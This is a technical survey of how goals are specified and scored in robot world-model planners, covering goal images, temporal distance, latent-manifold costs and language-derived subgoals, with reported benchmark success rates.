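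The achiever learns to reach goals by practising on images from the agent's own experience, which grows as the explorer finds new situations. The achiever receives the encoded goal image as input, so it can pursue a new goal without further training. The explorer and the achiever each control half of the episodes in the real environment. When the researchers removed the explorer in a test with coloured blocks, the agent never discovered the more interesting tasks.

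### Visual closeness and closeness in time

The achiever needs a reward for getting closer to the goal. One option is the cosine similarity between the current latent state $s_t$ and the latent state $s_g$ inferred from the goal image:

$$r_t = \frac{s_t\cdot s_g}{\|s_t\|\,\|s_g\|}$$

The other is the temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one situation to the other. A network $d_\omega$ learns to predict it from pairs of states in the same imagined rollout:

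$$d_\omega(\hat e_t,\hat e_{t+k}) \approx \frac{k}{H}, \qquad r_t = -\,d_\omega(\hat e_t, e_g)$$

Here $\hat e_t$ is the model's predicted image encoding for state $s_t$, $e_g$ is the encoding of the goal image, $k$ is the number of steps between the two states, and $H$ is the length of the rollout. One training pair in ten combines images from different rollouts and has the maximum distance as its label, because pairs from a single rollout are never further apart than the length of that rollout.

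To see how the two rewards differ, suppose a latent state has five entries, four tracking a robot's arm and one tracking a light switch. The goal is $(1,1,1,1,1)$. In state A the arm matches the goal picture but the switch is off, so the state is $(1,1,1,1,-1)$ and its cosine similarity to the goal is 0.6. In state B the switch is on but the arm is out of place, so the state is $(-1,-1,1,1,1)$ and the similarity is 0.2. To get from A to the goal, the arm has to leave its matching pose while the switch is still off, which lowers the similarity to −0.2.

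Temporal distance reverses the order and ranks B above A. Suppose the robot needs 12 steps from A to reach the switch, press it and return, and 3 steps from B to return the arm. With $H = 15$, the rewards are −0.8 for A and −0.2 for B. The reward also increases with every step towards the switch.

### Why the better measure depended on the robot

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on 40 goal images from four simulated settings. In the kitchen, an arm had to operate things such as a light switch, a cabinet and a kettle. In the bins setting, an arm had to move two coloured blocks. The other two settings had a two-legged and a four-legged robot that had to take up poses such as lying down or balancing. These are the average success rates:

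| Goal reward | Kitchen | Blocks and bins | Four-legged robot | Two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 6.0% | 45.8% | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| Temporal distance | 37.5% | 69.4% | 31.4% | 36.7% |
| Best earlier method | 0.2% | 35.4% | 22.5% | 40.0% |

The researchers explain the reversal by what each robot controls directly. A walking robot controls its own joints, and only its body has to change to match the goal picture. A state that looks like the goal is therefore usually close to it, and the agent can use this similarity from the start, whereas it has to learn temporal distance from scratch. A robot arm in a kitchen also controls itself directly, but it has to reach a kettle before it can move it. Because the arm is much easier to match than the objects, an agent rewarded for similarity matches the arm and neglects the objects. Temporal distance gives the arm's position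 little weight because the arm can return to it in a few steps.

The results also depended on how the researchers scored success. In the kitchen, they checked the positions of the objects and ignored the arm's final pose. For the walking robots, they scored the worst-matching joint and ignored where the robot stood. Temporal distance suited the kitchen because the objects they scored were also what took longest to change. The same reward would give little weight to the arm's pose, even if a person wanted the arm folded away after cooking.

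*Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) keeps LEXA's temporal distance and improves how the agent chooses practice goals. Its simulated arm learned to stack three blocks. But the agent received positions and joint angles instead of images, so the results don't show whether temporal distance works when parts of a picture are irrelevant.

### Temporal distance in later planners

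In later results, temporal distance isn't always better for objects. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, added a temporal cost to LeWorldModel, learned from the order of frames in recordings. They compared planning with this cost to planning with plain latent distance, using the same trained model. The temporal cost did slightly better at moving between two rooms (100% against 99%) and at positioning an arm in Reacher (97% against 95%). It did worse at moving a cube (77.0% against 82.2%) and much worse on Push-T (69.0% against 86.0%).

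The Push-T gap was measured on one trained model. With five new models and a larger set of goals, it shrank to 5.5 points (70.9% against 76.4%). The temporal cost still better predicted how many steps separated two recorded frames. Most of its failures came after the agent had touched the block and had to adjust its position and angle. At that stage most outcomes are only a few steps from the goal, so their temporal distances are probably too similar to guide fine adjustments, whereas latent distance still changes when the block is slightly crooked.

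It also matters which predicted states a planner scores. *Time-to-Goal* (November 2026), which trains a temporal cost on top of a frozen world model, finds that scoring mainly the last few states leaves room for intermediate actions that a task requires. In the light-switch example, a planner that scored every state by its similarity to the goal picture would penalise the arm for leaving the pose shown there, even if the plan ended with the switch on.

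### The arm still outweighs the object

Newer image encoders haven't removed the problem that LEXA had in the kitchen. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured it directly on nine object-handling tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They placed the simulated arm and the object independently, in 30 arrangements per task. They then compared two changes to the picture:

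- moving only the robot's hand, by 5 centimetres;
- leaving only the object off target, by the margin that separates success from failure.

In JEPA-WM, a planner that uses frozen DINOv2 image features, a small error in the hand's position produced 2.6 to 14 times as much latent distance as leaving the task unfinished, so correcting the hand reduces the distance more than finishing the task does. The bias was worse with raw pixels, at 6.3 to 35 times. Three other pretrained encoders showed the same bias, except on one task where the two changes produced equal distances with CLIP.

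The features contain the object's position, since a linear probe located the object to within the margin for success on every task. But image patches showing the robot covered about half of the picture and accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance, so the error comes from giving the robot too much weight.

The researchers then replaced the learned dynamics with a copy of the true simulator, which ruled out prediction errors, and let the planner choose actions for six of these tasks. It solved none of 72 episodes. A learned temporal cost called TEMPO also solved none, because the arm's travel time dominated its estimates. This limits the explanation that worked for LEXA, since most of the temporal distance reflects the arm's travel when the arm takes longer to reach a button than to press it.

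Another cost function measured the distance from the hand to the object before contact and from the object to the target afterwards. It solved 68% of the episodes in the simulator, but almost none when the learned model made the predictions, because the model didn't predict contact accurately enough.

### Aiming at a nearby picture

Sakib and colleagues kept the planner's flawed cost function but replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. The planner then solved 65 of the 72 episodes. The arm and the object move together in the recording, so to match the demonstrator's next arm pose, the robot has to make roughly the same movement, which also moves the object. This is a best-case result because the test used the true simulator and a demonstration of the exact task.

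Their practical method, Graph Anchors, finds such targets in the recordings on which the world model trained:

1. It encodes every fifth frame and links each one to the next frame in the same recording.
2. It also links frames from different recordings if their latent states are very close.
3. It finds the shortest route through these links from the current image to the goal image.
4. It gives the planner a frame a few moves along that route as its target, then repeats the search after the robot has moved.

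For tasks with objects, a jump between recordings counts as three moves. Without this penalty, the route often jumps to a frame where the block is somewhere else, even though no recorded push would move it there.

On Push-T with goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel's own planner succeeded 5% of the time. Success rose to 30% with targets six moves ahead and no penalty for jumps, and to 71% with targets two moves ahead and the penalty. Success at moving a cube rose less, from 19% to 39%, and many of the failures happened before the arm touched the cube. A rival method that copies a single recording reached 53% on the cube, but it must be given the number of steps to the goal in advance.

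Graph Anchors needs recordings that cover the route. It also doesn't establish what the person wanted from the picture. Once the goal is within two moves, the planner aims at the original image again, including the arm's pose. (The method also helps with goals behind walls, where latent distance fails for a different reason.)

### Separating the agent's motion from outside motion

Some irrelevant objects in a picture move by themselves. If a ball rolls through the scene, the distance to the goal image changes even when the agent stands still. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactorWorld, which is meant to remove this effect by splitting LeWorldModel's latent state into separate codes for the fixed scene, the agent and outside objects.

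Training combines four paths of the agent with four paths of an outside object in the same scene, which gives 16 versions of events. The agent's code should stay the same when only the outside object's path changes. To prevent collapse, each code must also predict the position and motion of the thing it represents.

The separation worked well in MiniGrid with a randomly moving ball. Changing the ball's path shifted LeWorldModel's original latent state about half as far (0.51) as changing the agent's path. In the new agent code, the ratio was 0.13.

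The benefit for planning was smaller. Adding the separated codes raised success from 78.8% to 82.4%, but results with the undivided latent state varied by about 3 points between runs. An ordinary cross-entropy search on the undivided state succeeded only 13.6% of the time, so most of FactorWorld's advantage comes from its planner. The planner uses networks trained on labelled examples to extract the agent's position, the goal's location and the obstacles from the latent state, then searches a map built from them. In two driving simulators, the separated codes made almost no difference.

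An agent also can't tell whether a movement matters just from what caused it. In LEXA's kitchen, the kettle moves only when the robot moves it, and moving it is the point of the task. A delivery robot waiting for a pedestrian to cross has to track motion it didn't cause.

### Several pictures, masks and target poses

A goal image shows one particular outcome, while a person often has a whole set of acceptable outcomes in mind. Take the instruction "put the cube in a cup, any cup will do". With two cups on the table, two pictures could show the two acceptable results, but the planner has to combine them correctly. Suppose the cups are at positions −1 and 1 on a line and the cube is at $x$. Adding the squared distances gives

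$$(x+1)^2 + (x-1)^2 = 2x^2 + 2$$

which is lowest at $x = 0$, on the table between the cups. Taking the smaller of the two distances instead gives a cost of zero at either cup. A sum suits goals that must all hold, and a minimum suits alternatives. The pictures don't indicate which of these the person means.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, combined goals on a real robot arm by adding their scores. Their model, S-JEPA, scores a plan for each goal by how well it can recover the goal's latent state from a noisy copy, given the plan's actions. One picture showed a banana in a bowl and another showed a tomato in it. The robot completed the combined goal in 9 of 10 trials with both pictures, and in 4 or 5 of 10 with one picture, depending on which was used.

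The researchers also used ambiguous pictures, such as a close-up of a cube in a cup that didn't show which cup it was. The robot did what the testers intended in 12 of 30 trials with such pictures alone, and in 26 when they added an instruction in words. The ambiguity would help someone who would accept any cup. Cropping a picture is therefore a crude way to leave part of a goal unspecified, although the crop still shows what one particular cup looks like.

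A mask shows more directly which part of the goal image matters. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the goal is a black-and-white image that marks the target object's pixels. The system recomputes this mask at every step and adds it to the camera image. Because the mask shows only the object's location and outline, the method can work for objects that are new to the agent. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) gets its masks from a detector that takes the object's name as text, so a person doesn't have to draw them.

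These masks identify an object but don't specify what should happen to it, which the second system specifies with a separate reward based on distance. A person could instead mark a region of the goal image and have the planner ignore everything outside it. This would remove much of the arm's influence, but the arm can cover the object, and many encoders mix information from the whole picture into every patch.

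A person can also leave the arm out of the goal altogether. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) trains a small network to turn a target pose, such as the desired position of a cube, into a latent goal. Planning towards this goal worked as well as planning towards a full observation of the finished scene. On the cube task, where the target leaves the arm free, the network also needed the current latent state as an input, and success fell by up to 10 points without it. The person specifies only the cube's pose, and the network fills in the rest of the goal to suit the current situation. To learn this, the network needs training examples with known poses, so the method still requires the named variables as labels.

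None of these methods can express "carry the cup to the table and never spill". A plan that spills coffee on the way can end in the same picture as one that doesn't, for instance if the puddle is out of view. LeWorldModel scores only the last predicted state, so it would rate the two plans equally. Expressing the rule would require a cost function that applies to every state along the way and detects spills of many shapes.

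The goal "keep the room tidy" has no final state. S-JEPA's robot arm stops when its score indicates that it has reached the goal, which is right for putting a cube in a cup but wrong for a room that people keep using. A preference prior that applies at every time step would keep the agent working, but someone would still have to define "tidy". If the definition were a single photograph, the robot would treat a book moved to another shelf as a mess.

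## LeWorldModel: measuring how far away the goal is

In TwoRoom, a dot has to move from one room to another through the only door in the wall between them. This task is a simple test of goal images because the image changes only with the dot's position, with no irrelevant detail like the arm pose in LEXA's kitchen. LeWorldModel still does badly when the goal is far away, and several studies from 2026 trace most of these failures to how its planner measures the distance to the goal.

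The planner searches for the actions whose predicted final latent state $\hat z_H$ has the lowest latent goal cost:

$$C(\hat z_H) = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2, \qquad z_g = E(o_g)$$

$E$ is the encoder and $o_g$ is the goal image. The cost is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two 192-entry vectors.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the same rule earlier in *DINO-WM*. They wanted a world model that wasn't tied to one task, so they avoided learning from rewards. They froze the pretrained image encoder DINOv2 and trained only the latent dynamics. DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each image patch and reached 90% of its goals on Push-T. With a single DINO vector for the whole image, it reached 44%, probably because that vector loses detail about where things are.

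LeWorldModel also uses a single vector per image, but trains the encoder together with the dynamics. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists its published success rates for goals 25 steps away as 96% on Push-T, 87% on TwoRoom, 86% on Reacher and 74% on moving a cube. In the paper's own tests with goals 50 steps away, the rates were 60%, 56%, 72% and 64% respectively.

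TwoRoom is the easiest of these tasks, and DINO-WM reached 100% on it at 25 steps. Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel's training penalty may hurt it here, since it is hard to spread a two-dimensional environment over a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But their linear probe recovered the dot's position from the latent state with a correlation of 0.996. They conclude that the latent state contains enough information and that the problem is elsewhere, such as in the dynamics or the planning.

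### Latent distance stops rising

In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and trained it on TwoRoom. The rebuilt model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, even though it had 150 steps to reach the farther goals and 50 to reach the nearer ones. The original LeWorldModel weights, as released, scored 84% and 14% on the same two tests.

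Each figure comes from 50 episodes. The longer test also uses an unusual set of routes, because its goals are 100 steps ahead and recordings last at most 101 frames. Only recordings in which the agent ran out of time are long enough.

Prediction errors could have caused the failures. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), a second paper from August 2026, tested this by rolling the model forward along recorded actions and comparing each predicted latent state with the encoding of the real frame. After 25 steps, which is as far ahead as the planner looks, the error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. After 75 steps, it was 19%. The predictions were therefore good enough for much longer plans than the planner makes.

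The cost was much less reliable. Singh encoded images of the dot at known positions and compared latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs:

| True distance (arena units) | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance rises over the first 40 units or so, is nearly flat by 80, and falls slightly beyond 120, so the planner can lower its cost by moving the dot away from the goal. The failures fit this pattern. The planner reached every goal that started less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the dot finished further from the goal than it started.

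Singh doesn't explain why the distance levels off, but the training penalty suggests a reason. For two unrelated points $x$ and $y$ from the standard 192-dimensional Gaussian that it favours,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2 = 2\times 192 = 384$$

so they are typically about $\sqrt{384}\approx 19.6$ apart, and in this many dimensions nearly all pairs are close to that figure. The plateau in the table is at about 20. Once two positions are far enough apart for their latent states to be effectively unrelated, latent distance has little room to grow.

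The dot's position was still easy to recover. Singh fitted a linear probe to 350 latent states and tested it on 150 others. It had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and an average error of 1.7 units.

The Gaussian also helps explain how the probe can succeed where the cost fails. If the latent states vary equally in every direction, any two directions contribute on average only 4 of the 384, or about 1% of the squared distance. A probe can find the two directions that track position and ignore the rest, but the planner's cost gives all 192 the same weight. (The real latent states weren't spread this evenly, so position may have had a larger share.)

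### Nearness and reachability

Singh then tried two replacements for the cost, leaving the encoder, dynamics and search unchanged. The first used the probe to turn the predicted state and the goal into positions, and measured the distance between them. The second was a temporal distance, as in LEXA, learned by a small network from recordings without position labels.

| Cost | Correlation with true distance | Change in cost when a wall is in the way | Success at 25 steps | Success at 100 steps |
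|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | None | 92% | 88% |
| Temporal distance | 0.82 | +24% | 98% | 98% |

With only 50 steps to reach the distant goals, the agent still succeeded 92% of the time using the temporal cost, compared with 20% using the original cost.

The temporal cost predicts spatial distance less well than decoded position does, but it plans better because it accounts for the wall. Suppose the dot and the goal are 10 units apart on opposite sides of the wall, and the door is 60 units along it. The route through the door is about $2\sqrt{5^2+60^2}\approx 120$ units long. Five steps typically cover about 13 units, so a 25-step plan covers about 66 and ends just past the door, roughly 54 units from the goal. A planner that measures distance by position would leave the dot by the wall, because this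 plan increases its distance from the goal from 10 units to 54. But the plan completes more than half of the journey when progress is measured by the steps remaining.

To check that the network had learned this, Singh compared pairs of positions 40 to 60 units apart. The network estimated an average of 35 steps when both positions were in the same room and 45 when the wall was between them. The distance between decoded positions can't reflect this difference, but it still worked well because a straight line is often close to the real route. The gap between 88% and 98% is only five episodes out of 50, so the wall comparison is better evidence for this explanation than the success rates.

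With the temporal cost, planning reached goals 100 steps away using 25-step rollouts. This also qualifies the finding in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) that planning fails when the goal lies beyond the end of the imagined rollout, even with a perfect predictor. Planning can succeed with rollouts that stop well short of the goal if the cost falls steadily along the way.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, separately prove a general version of the earlier stretching example, showing that latent distance can rank the same two goals in opposite orders in two world models that both predict perfectly. When they gave LeWorldModel's planner a learned estimate of the steps remaining, its success rate on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away rose from 13% to 73%.

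But the results suggest that the search matters too. With the same estimate, a network trained to improve plans reached 99%. On PLDM, another latent world model, the new estimate didn't help the original search, which went from 52% to 49%, while the trained network reached 94%.

### Why the repair did worse on the original weights

With the released LeWorldModel weights, the ranking of the two fixes reversed. Decoded position raised success at 100 steps from 14% to 70%, while temporal distance raised it to 34%.

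Singh blames a mismatch between training and planning. The temporal network was first trained on encodings of real frames, but the planner uses it to score predicted latent states. The mismatch made little difference with Singh's own model, where the network's average error was 12.5 steps on real states and 12.9 on predicted ones. The released model's one-step predictions were about three and a half times less accurate, and the network's error rose from 10.4 steps on real states to 18.0 on predicted ones. A linear probe's error usually grows gradually as its inputs become less familiar, but a nonlinear network's estimates can be far off.

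Singh got the 34% after retraining the network on predicted states as well, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. This is lower than the 12.9 steps of the network that reached 98%, so average error can't fully explain the low result. The predicted states used in retraining came from recorded actions, whereas the planner tries thousands of other action sequences and favours those with the lowest scores, including scores that are low by mistake. If this mismatch explains the low result, it is the same weakness that lets a policy exploit a reward head.

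The study covers one environment, with one random seed per checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights). Singh compared four checkpoints and found that those whose latent distance tracked true distance better also reached more of the distant goals. But the checkpoints also differed in how many past frames they used and how they processed images and actions, so the comparison can't show what makes latent distance track true distance less well. Singh also writes that checkpoints with more accurate predictions reached fewer distant goals, but the figures don't quite fit this. Of the three checkpoints with reported errors, the most accurate had a 26% success rate on distant goals, while the second most accurate had 14%.

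### Distances along the latent manifold

In October 2026, *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues) tested a different cost on all four LeWorldModel tasks. The paper proposes that the latent states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer than 192 dimensions. A straight line between two states can leave this surface and pass through points that don't correspond to any real situation.

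Suppose the latent states form a circle of radius 1 with a 10-degree gap. The goal is at one end of the gap and the agent is at the other. The straight-line distance is 0.17, but the agent has to travel 6.1 units around the circle. Its first moves all increase the straight-line distance, so the planner keeps the agent in place. When the researchers mapped LeWorldModel's cost in TwoRoom, they found regions far from the goal with misleadingly low costs. In every failed episode, the agent was trapped in one region for the rest of the run.

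Their Neighborhood Graph Cost estimates distance along the surface:

1. It encodes a random sample of the training images.
2. It links two latent states if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the link is the straight-line distance between them.
3. It calculates the shortest route through these links between every pair of states.
4. During planning, it connects the predicted state and the goal to the four nearest states in the graph, and uses the length of the shortest route between them as the cost. If the two are already very close, it uses the straight line.

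The method doesn't train a network, and the graph doesn't depend on actions or the order of frames. (Graph Anchors, by contrast, follows the order of frames in recordings to choose a nearby target.) Most of the calculation happens in advance, so each search takes at most 7% longer.

For the most distant goals tested, success rose from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom and from 81% to 100% on Reacher. Success rose less on tasks with objects, from 35% to 51% on the cube task and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. These figures are more reliable than Singh's because each comes from 300 start-goal pairs, with three planning runs per pair.

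You et al. also ruled out two simpler explanations. The graph didn't help only by keeping the planner close to familiar latent states, since success on distant TwoRoom goals was just 41% when they kept the graph's states but measured straight-line distances between them. The original search wasn't too small either, since four times as many candidate plans improved its success by at most 3.2 points.

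The graph represents physical contact poorly. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder places these states close together, the graph treats them as nearly equivalent. Its links also have the same length in both directions, so it can't represent a change that is easy to make and hard to undo.

### Learning from progressively farther starts

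An agent can also learn a better cost function through practice. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (November 2026) did this in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, using a frozen image encoder, I-JEPA. They added a small network, the adapter, that adjusts the predicted state and the encoded goal before the planner compares them. The adapter initially changes nothing, so the first plans use ordinary latent distance.

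Ordinary latent distance often works close to the goal, so the agent first attempts the task from nearby positions, and the adapter learns from these attempts. The agent then starts from further away, guided by the improved cost function, and the process repeats until the starting positions cover the whole environment.

The adapter learns from pairs of images. In a successful episode, a later image should usually have a lower cost than an earlier one, so the loss for a pair is

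$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; m + c_{\text{later}} - c_{\text{earlier}}\}$$

where $m$ is the required margin. If $m=0.1$ and the costs are 0.5 for the earlier image and 0.6 for the later one, the loss is 0.2. It drops to zero once the later image's cost is 0.4 or less. Images from failed episodes also form pairs, in which the one more similar to earlier successful routes counts as closer to the goal.

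Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested the adapter on 50 cases in each of two environments, with goals it hadn't trained on. In DotWall, which has two rooms and a door, success rose from 54% to 98%. Most of the gain came when the goal was in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. In PointMaze, a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%, and all the gain came on routes with a detour. The adapter's cost also ordered positions better in DotWall layouts that were new to it.

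This method needs more from the environment than the graph does. The DotWall adapter learned from 6,121 practice episodes, and the researchers had to be able to start the agent at chosen positions and detect when it succeeded. A grid of starting positions is manageable for a ball with two coordinates, but the number of starting positions needed grows rapidly as more things can vary. The training signal is also imperfect because a successful route can include a detour. The researchers removed loops to reduce this problem.

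### Errors of the cost and errors of the dynamics

A plan can fail because the dynamics predicted the wrong outcome or because the cost misjudged a correctly predicted one. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in LeWorldModel's failed attempts to move a cube. They reset the simulator to the moment of planning, carried out both the original plan and another that the search had considered, and encoded the actual outcomes.

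In one case, the original plan left the cube 10 cm from its target, while the alternative brought it to within 1.5 cm and succeeded. Yet the encoded outcome of the failed plan had the lower cost, 207 against 345. A more accurate dynamics model couldn't have corrected this ranking, because these costs were computed from the real outcomes.

In another case, the cost correctly ranked the real outcomes, at 227 for the original plan and 81 for the successful alternative. But the dynamics model wrongly predicted outcomes with costs of 3 and 55, respectively, which gave the planner reason to prefer the plan that failed.

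A third failure began with a change in the image's appearance, though nothing had moved. When Zeng and colleagues restored the original appearance for the first round of planning only, the robot succeeded. The irrelevant visual change had evidently affected the latent state the encoder produced.

These cases illustrate each kind of error but don't show how common it is. You and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator and encoded the image at the end of each candidate plan, which removes all prediction errors. These are the success rates for the most distant goals, from 100 pairs per task:

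| Task | Original cost, learned dynamics | Original cost, true simulator | Graph cost, learned dynamics | Graph cost, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, almost all the failures came from the cost, and perfect predictions didn't help without a better cost. On the cube task, perfect predictions added 7 points with the original cost and 24 with the graph cost. More accurate dynamics therefore help more once the cost ranks outcomes properly. Push-T remained difficult even with both improvements, so its failures must also have other causes, such as how the encoder represents contact.

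Zeng and colleagues retrained the world model but kept the original cost function. Their method, PhyLatent, trains the encoder to give similar latent states to differently coloured versions of the same scene. It also trains a network to predict physical quantities, such as the cube's position, from the latent state, and pushes the predictions for different actions apart. For goals 25 steps away, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 81.7% on the cube task, and from 79.9% to 86.5% on average over the four LeWorldModel tasks.

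Much of the gain on the cube task came from predicting physical quantities, which alone raised success to 80.7%. This prediction needs labels from the simulator's symbolic state during training, but not during planning. On Reacher, using it alone lowered success from 82.3% to 67.2%.

Jiang and colleagues also kept the original cost function. They trained the dynamics model on its own predictions and started the search from actions that a network had inferred from the current state and the goal. They report 96% on the cube task at 25 steps, compared with LeWorldModel's published 74%. So for nearby goals, a better dynamics model and a better starting point for the search can help a lot without a new cost function.

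### A goal the model contains and the planner misses

In TwoRoom, the goal image specified the right place, and the encoder preserved that information almost perfectly. The planner still sent the dot the wrong way because its cost function used the information poorly. A successful probe shows that some calculation on the latent state can recover the goal's meaning, but the cost function may not perform that calculation.

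Checking whether an agent has the right goal therefore requires testing the cost function as well as the latent state. Singh's comparison of latent and true distance is one such test. It needs no planning but does need a measure of true progress, which is easy to define for a dot in two rooms but harder for LEXA's arm and kettle.

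## LAGO: goals stated in words

LAGO, a world model from 2026, converts an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" into target states in its latent space and plans towards them. The same instruction works on any map that has a dragon, whereas a goal image has to be made again for each map. The designer seems able to name a goal as easily as a cell in a grid world, but only after the model has learned which latent states the words refer to.

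(Words can also play a different part. In LaLa-World, Song and colleagues describe the agent's actions in words, such as "move slightly left", but the goal is still an encoded image.)

### GenRL: a link borrowed from a video model

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, took the link between words and images from an existing video-language model, InternVideo2. It turns either a sentence or a clip of eight frames into a vector of 768 numbers, and a sentence gets a vector similar to those of clips it describes. GenRL's own world model is much like Dreamer's but learns without rewards. Two more networks join the models:

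- The connector takes the vector of a clip and predicts the latent states that the world model's encoder would produce for it.
- The aligner takes the vector of a sentence and shifts it towards where the vector of a matching clip would be.

The aligner matters because sentences and clips lie in somewhat different parts of the shared space, and the connector trains only on clips. The agent's recordings had no text labels, so the researchers added noise to the clip vectors and trained the aligner to remove it. Without the aligner, the average score fell from 0.76 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is an expert's.

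An actor then trains on imagined rollouts, with a reward for states that resemble the targets. On 14 tasks in the recordings, GenRL averaged 0.80. The best alternative, which compared imagined states with the sentence in InternVideo2's space, averaged 0.70.

It took some searching to find the right wording. The prompt that made a four-legged robot run was "spider running fast", and the one for sitting on the knees was "praying". The decoder can help with this search by showing the target states as a video before training starts.

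GenRL was also limited by the recordings it was trained on. When Mazzaglia and colleagues asked a robot arm to open a kitchen cabinet, it sometimes reached for the cabinet without opening it, probably because the recordings never showed the cabinet opening. In Minecraft, the decoded targets were blurry. The researchers thought these might be good enough for "navigate to a beach" but not for "attack a zombie".

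### From an instruction to an action

In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) instead train LAGO on instructions paired with recordings from the environment itself. LAGO learns the environment's dynamics from 50,000 transitions, most of them from random actions. It learns what instructions mean from 10,000 expert demonstrations, each paired with an instruction. The actions in these demonstrations don't need to be recorded.

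LAGO encodes images with a frozen DINOv2, as DINO-WM does, and a language model turns the instruction into a vector of 768 numbers. A single predictor then does two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent state. Given an instruction and a completion value $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent state after that share of the remaining task. For a demonstration of $G$ frames, numbered from 0, training picks a current frame $j$ and a later frame $k$, and uses

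$$\rho = \frac{k-j}{G-1-j}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{subgoal}} = \|\tilde z_\rho - z_k\|^2$$

where $\tilde z_\rho$ is the prediction and $z_k$ is the encoding of the later frame. In a demonstration of 21 frames, the halfway target is frame 10 at the start and frame 15 once the agent has reached frame 10.

The dragon comes from Kingdom, a grid world in which a knight moves among walls, water and four other characters. The layout changes in every episode, and stepping into water ends it. To reach the left of the dragon, LAGO does the following:

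1. It encodes the current image and the instruction.
2. It predicts five subgoals, for $\rho$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each prediction starts from the current state, so errors don't build up from one subgoal to the next.
3. It runs the cross-entropy method for ten rounds, each with 300 sequences of ten actions, and scores the rollouts against the subgoals.
4. After the knight has moved, it predicts new subgoals from the new image and plans again.

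The cost in the third step is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \lambda^k\left(-\tau \ln \sum_{h=1}^{10} e^{-d(\hat z_h,\, z_k^{\text{sg}})/\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ is the mean squared difference between a predicted state and a subgoal, and $\lambda$ can give later subgoals less weight. Because $\tau$ is only 0.001, each term is close to the distance between a subgoal and the nearest state in the rollout. A plan therefore has to pass near each subgoal at some point, but needn't stay there.

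Suppose the agent starts at 0 on a line and has subgoals at 1 and 3. Plan A visits 1, 2 and 3, and plan B visits 1 and then stays at 2. If the cost counts only the closest approach to each subgoal, it is 0 for A and 1 for B. If it instead summed the squared distances from every step to every subgoal, it would be 10 for A and 8 for B, so the agent would choose B and never reach 3. In Kingdom, with goals ten steps away, LAGO succeeded in 70% of trials with its usual cost and in none with a plain sum.

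### Success with words and with pictures

Barbeau and colleagues compared LAGO with four planners that use goal images, including DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, and with a policy that copies the demonstrated actions. All the planners used a horizon of ten steps. The perfect subgoals in the table come from the true shortest route.

| Task and distance | Best image-goal planner | LAGO | LAGO with perfect subgoals | Copying policy |
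|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 35 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 155 steps | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 2 steps | 98% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Kingdom, 10 steps | 15% | 84% | 98% | 30% |
| Kingdom, 18 steps | 0% | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| Cube, shortest distance | 86% | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| Cube, longest distance | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

LAGO's subgoals probably account for most of its advantage, so these results don't show that words make better goals than pictures. LAGO uses subgoals learned from demonstrations, while most of the image-goal planners aim directly at the final picture. When the researchers gave DINO-WM perfect subgoals, it reached 100% on the 155-step TwoRoom task and 88% on the ten-step Kingdom task. A version of LAGO that predicted its subgoals from a goal image would be a fairer comparison.

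The instructions for TwoRoom and the cube task also contain coordinates, for example "move the cube to position [0.425, -0.100]". Such a goal is effectively symbolic, although it is written as a sentence, and LAGO's success on TwoRoom shows that a world model can learn to use one. The person giving the instruction doesn't need to know about the latent space. But someone had to label the demonstrations with positions, which is easy in a simulator and much harder with a real camera.

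### Scoring images against a sentence

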